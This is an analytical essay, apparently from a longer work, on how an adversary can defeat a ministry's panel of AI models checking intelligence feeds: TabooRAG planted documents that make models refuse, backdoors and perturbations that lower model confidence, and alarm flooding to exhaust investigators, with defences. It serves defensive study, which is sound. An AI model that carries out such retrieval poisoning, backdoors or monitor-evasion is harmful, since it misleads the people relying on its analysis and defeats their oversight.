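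The attack transfers because builders train their models to refuse similar things, which Li and colleagues call "alignment homogeneity". They prepared the documents on their own models, without querying the target systems. They then tested the documents on nine models, with 200 questions from each of three datasets. Each system retrieved five documents. The success rates exclude questions that a model failed to answer even without an attack.

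| Dataset | Questions blocked, lowest to highest of nine models | Questions blocked on GPT-5.2 | Planted document retrieved for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 61.6–81.2% | 76.3% | 82.4% |
| MS MARCO | 46.0–68.5% | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| HotpotQA | 61.1–94.5% | 94.5% | 100% |

Judging by the last two columns, GPT-5.2 refused 93–97% of the time once the search had found the planted document. The model the attacker had practised on made little difference. Documents prepared on the small Llama-3-8B blocked 78% of Natural Questions queries on that model and 83% on GPT-5.2.

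None of the six defences that Li and colleagues tried on GPT-5.2 worked well on all three datasets. A fake-news classifier lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 76% to 54% but had almost no effect on MS MARCO, where rewording the question helped most. Checking each refusal a second time made almost no difference, because the planted document also supplied a plausible reason for refusing.

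### Counting refusals

If TabooRAG makes at least two of the ministry's three models refuse to answer, software that compares only their answers has at most one answer left, so it can't make a comparison and raises no alarm. If each model refused 70% of the time, independently of the others, at least two would refuse on 78% of questions.

The models' refusals were correlated. Li and colleagues measured how closely each pair of models agreed on which questions the attack blocked, using 200 questions with usable results from all nine models. Agreement averaged 0.25 on a scale where independent models score about 0 and identical ones score 1. The correlation also held across developers. The share of models from other families blocked by a document predicted fairly well whether that document would block a given model, with an average AUROC of 0.80.

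This measurement is more direct than the studies of ordinary mistakes because the models faced the same planted documents. The correlation of 0.25 is somewhat encouraging for the ministry. The errors of leading models used as judges had a correlation of 0.56, so 0.25 leaves much more room for one model to behave differently. At 0.25, the earlier formula predicts that three models that each refuse 70% of the time would split between answering and refusing on about 47% of questions. The software would detect this split if it recorded a refusal as a distinct response. But the measurement covers only refusals, and models might agree either more or less about which false claims to believe.

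The ministry therefore needs a second alarm that goes off when models refuse more often than usual on a subject, even if they all refuse together. It will also raise false alarms. Some models refuse far more readily than others, so the usual rate has to come from each model's own record on each subject.

Removing documents one at a time works better for refusals than for conflicting answers. If the whole panel refuses to discuss the frontier district until the analyst removes one document, and then answers from the other nineteen, that document is suspect. A genuine court order could have the same effect, but genuine documents that make a whole panel refuse must be rare. The greater danger is that nobody runs the test, because troop movements sound like a restricted subject and an analyst may accept the refusal as normal caution.

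### Attacks on a model's confidence

Some checks measure the models' confidence as well as their agreement, and the ministry might reasonably want a warning when all three models give the same answer with low confidence. An adversary can then cause doubt without changing any answer. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) distinguishes under-confidence attacks, which raise a model's uncertainty, from over-confidence attacks, which lower it. Both leave the predicted label unchanged, so the user has little reason to suspect an attack.

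The method comes from image recognition. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to photographs that lowered a network's confidence when its label was right and raised it when the label was wrong. They discarded any change that altered the label. They then measured the error rate among images the network labelled with confidence above a cut-off, averaged over every possible cut-off. For the network EfficientNetB0, this error rate rose from 6.9% to 30.1%, while accuracy across all images stayed at 77.67%.

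Combining several networks helped only a little. With five networks, the same error rate rose from 6.4% to 29.1% when Galil and El-Yaniv prepared the changes on networks of other types, and to 38.1% when they used networks of the same type. When the attack had full access to the networks, larger groups resisted it better than smaller ones. But all five networks shared one design, and the score was their average confidence rather than their disagreement, so the experiment is weak evidence about three models from different builders. The attack also requires knowing the right answers. An adversary who only wants to spread doubt doesn't need to know them and can lower the confidence of every answer.

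Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built a backdoor with a similar effect into four language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with six options. When the trigger was present, the model spread its probability almost evenly over the options but still gave its original choice slightly more than the others. With the simplest trigger, uncertainty rose on 97–100% of test questions. Any rise counted as a success, so these figures don't measure the size of the effect. The attacker must control the fine-tuning, so the threat comes from a corrupted supplier rather than from false web pages.

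Such an attack leaves the answer unchanged if the software always picks the most probable option, but most systems pick partly at random. If the leading option has a probability of 20% and the other five have 16% each, two runs of the same model will differ 83% of the time. The backdoor would then trigger a disagreement warning in a panel that simply compares answers, and asking the model five times wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The backdoor would also raise cross-model perplexity if the affected model were scoring the others' answers, since that model would give every option a low probability.

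Users can also ask a model how confident it is. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, lowered models' average stated confidence by up to 30% using synonyms, typing errors and added strings of words. The attacks often changed the answers as well, so they would work well for making models disagree but poorly for lowering confidence unnoticed. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried either didn't help or made things worse.

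The ministry therefore shouldn't settle a disagreement between models by following the more confident one. An adversary may have lowered the correct model's confidence, and the incorrect model may be highly confident, since *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* reports that misleading material often makes models confidently incorrect.

### Flooding the investigators

Suppose the check raises six ordinary alarms a day and the ministry's staff can investigate eight. If an adversary causes 18 more a day and the staff choose eight of the 24 at random, they have a one-in-three chance of investigating any given alarm about tampering that matters.

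If staff can investigate *c* alarms a day and receive *b* ordinary alarms and *a* added ones, the chance that a given alarm is investigated is *c*/(*a* + *b*) once the total exceeds *c*. With eight investigations and six ordinary alarms a day, the first two added alarms have no effect because the staff have room for them. Adding eighteen cuts the chance to 33%, and adding 74 would cut it to 10%. If the staff queue the remaining alarms instead of dropping them, eighteen added alarms a day make the backlog grow by sixteen a day, and after a working week it amounts to ten days' work.

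The adversary needs much less effort. TabooRAG needed about nine model calls to prepare a document, so eighteen documents would take about 160. An older attack by Shafran and colleagues needed 3,913 calls per document when Li and colleagues ran it for comparison. Publishing the documents where the ministry's searches will find them probably takes more effort than writing them.

A flood of this kind also makes the ministry's records misleading. If planted documents caused the eighteen extra alarms, those alarms are correct, because somebody did tamper with a source. Alarm precision therefore rises to at least 75%, far above what the check is likely to achieve in normal times, even though the check has become less useful to the ministry. A manager who judged the check by its precision would wrongly conclude that it had improved.

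Software can recover some of the lost time by tracing every alarm to a document before a person sees it. If three planted documents caused all eighteen splits, the staff have nine cases to examine instead of 24, and there is an 89% chance that they examine the important one. Tracing the alarms takes 552 model calls, with twenty removals and three runs without documents for each alarm, which costs little compared with a day of an analyst's work. This method fails if the adversary uses a different document each time.

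### How people respond to manufactured doubt

Deliberately triggering false alarms, the technical part of alert flooding, has been a known technique in network security since at least 2001. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss showed that an outsider could make Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, raise alarms on traffic that contained no real attack. Snort's detection rules were public, so it was easy to work out what would trigger them. The demonstration did not test how people respond to the alarms. It is plausible that tired staff then miss the real intrusion, but the evidence for this, cited by Axelsson, is indirect.

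Propaganda can exhaust people in a similar way. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, a 2016 RAND Corporation analysis by Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews, describes propaganda that is rapid, continuous and repetitive, uses many channels, and makes no effort to be consistent. It draws on psychological research to explain why volume and repetition can persuade people, but doesn't measure the propaganda's effect on any government's decisions. The inconsistency matters most for a panel of models, because three models given five incompatible stories about the troop trains could easily choose different ones, even though so many stories are a bad way to establish one false belief.

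The experimental evidence is better on the "liar's dividend", the benefit a person gets from dismissing a true report as fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, and some then read an invented denial in which the politician called the story misinformation. The denial raised support for the politician when the scandal was presented in text, but had little effect when it was presented on video.

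Most of the ministry's feed is text, so the result is concerning. An adversary could claim that the authentic call-up notice is fabricated, and the panel's split could make that claim more believable. But the experiments measured the public's opinions of politicians. They did not test trained analysts or doubt raised by an automated warning, so it is an inference that a disagreement check would strengthen the effect.

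*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) comes closer to the ministry's situation. In its experiments, people received an AI recommendation and a second opinion. The second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but more likely to reject it when it was right. Both effects depended on how often the second opinions agreed with the AI, while their stated source made no significant difference. This supports the idea that an adversary can cause people to reject good advice just by having another adviser contradict it. But the experiments had no adversary and measured the decisions of individuals, not those of an institution with rules for handling conflicting reports.

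### Rules for responding

The ministry can limit the damage by deciding in advance what it will do when the models disagree and nobody has found the reason. Suppose that failing to prepare for a real mobilisation would cause a loss of 100 units, and that a precaution such as recalling border staff from leave would prevent this but cause a loss of 5. The precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of mobilisation is above 5%. If A and B answer "exercise" and C answers "mobilisation", the analyst may put the chance anywhere between 10% and 60%. The precaution is worthwhile throughout that range, so the ministry can act at six o'clock and continue the inquiry afterwards.

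An adversary who knows the ministry's fixed default can also exploit it. They can make the ministry lose 5 units whenever they like, and twenty such alarms do as much harm as one missed mobilisation. If the default were to wait, an adversary who benefits from inaction would only need to make the models disagree. The best default therefore does little harm, is easy to reverse and doesn't help the most likely adversary, but there may not be one that meets all three conditions.

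Time limits on each inquiry help against both delay and flooding. If a full inquiry takes an hour, staff with eight hours can either complete eight full inquiries or spend twenty minutes on each of the 24 alarms. Checking all 24 briefly is better if a short check finds important tampering more than a third as often as a full inquiry does. However, short checks are most likely to miss careful forgeries.

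The staff can also examine urgent cases first instead of choosing every case at random. Suppose four of the 24 alarms concern decisions that ministers must make this week. The staff examine those four and draw four more at random from the other 20, so tampering with an urgent matter is certain to get attention and tampering elsewhere still has a one-in-five chance. An adversary can respond by aiming the decoys at urgent subjects, where the ministry probably has more sources and better specialists. Some inquiries should remain random because otherwise the adversary would know which subjects nobody checks.

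A sudden burst of alarms suggests that they share a cause. If alarms arose independently at an average of six a day, a day with at least 24 would occur by chance less than once in ten million days. But alarms don't arise independently. A border crisis, for example, produces confusing reports that lead models to disagree repeatedly without any tampering. A burst should therefore bring in more staff and prompt a search for a common origin, but it shouldn't count against any particular source. A patient adversary can avoid a burst by adding only three alarms a day, for a total of nine. A day with at least nine alarms would occur by chance about 15% of the time, yet the three extra alarms are enough to make the backlog grow by one case every day.

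The ministry should never reject a source only because the models disagree about it. Otherwise, anyone who can make the models disagree can remove a document from consideration, which is almost as useful to an attacker as deleting it. An analyst can instead mark document 14 as disputed, keep it in the feed, and seek outside confirmation. However, a forged notice will then stay in use longer, and ministers will more often have to read advice based on unverified information.

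### Why a higher threshold helps a careful forger

A more obvious response to a flood is to raise the alarm threshold. If five models are choosing between "exercise" and "mobilisation", a low threshold sets off the alarm on any dissent, while a higher one sets it off only on a three-to-two split.

The table compares a crude decoy, which changes each model's answer 20% of the time, with a strong forgery, which does so 90% of the time. It assumes that the models' answers change independently and would otherwise all be right.

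| Models that give the false answer | Decoy | Strong forgery | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | Under 0.1% | No alarm | No alarm |
| One | 41% | Under 0.1% | Alarm | No alarm |
| Two or three | 26% | 8% | Alarm | Alarm |
| Four | 0.6% | 33% | Alarm | No alarm |
| Five | Under 0.1% | 59% | No alarm | No alarm |

Raising the threshold cuts the share of decoys that cause an alarm from 67% to 26%, so the adversary has to plant about 2.6 times as many to cause the same number of alarms. But it also cuts detection of the strong forgery by a factor of five, from 41% to 8%. When only one model dissents, the software can't distinguish a decoy that has misled only that model from a forgery that has misled all the others. An adversary may even flood the system with decoys to get the threshold raised, then plant the forgery.

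The ministry can separate the two cases better by leaving the threshold low and checking whether removing the suspect document changes the panel's majority answer. Removing a decoy that misled one model leaves the majority unchanged, but removing a forgery that misled four moves it from "mobilisation" back to "exercise", and analysts should investigate that alarm first. As with any removal test, someone still has to find out whether the document is false.
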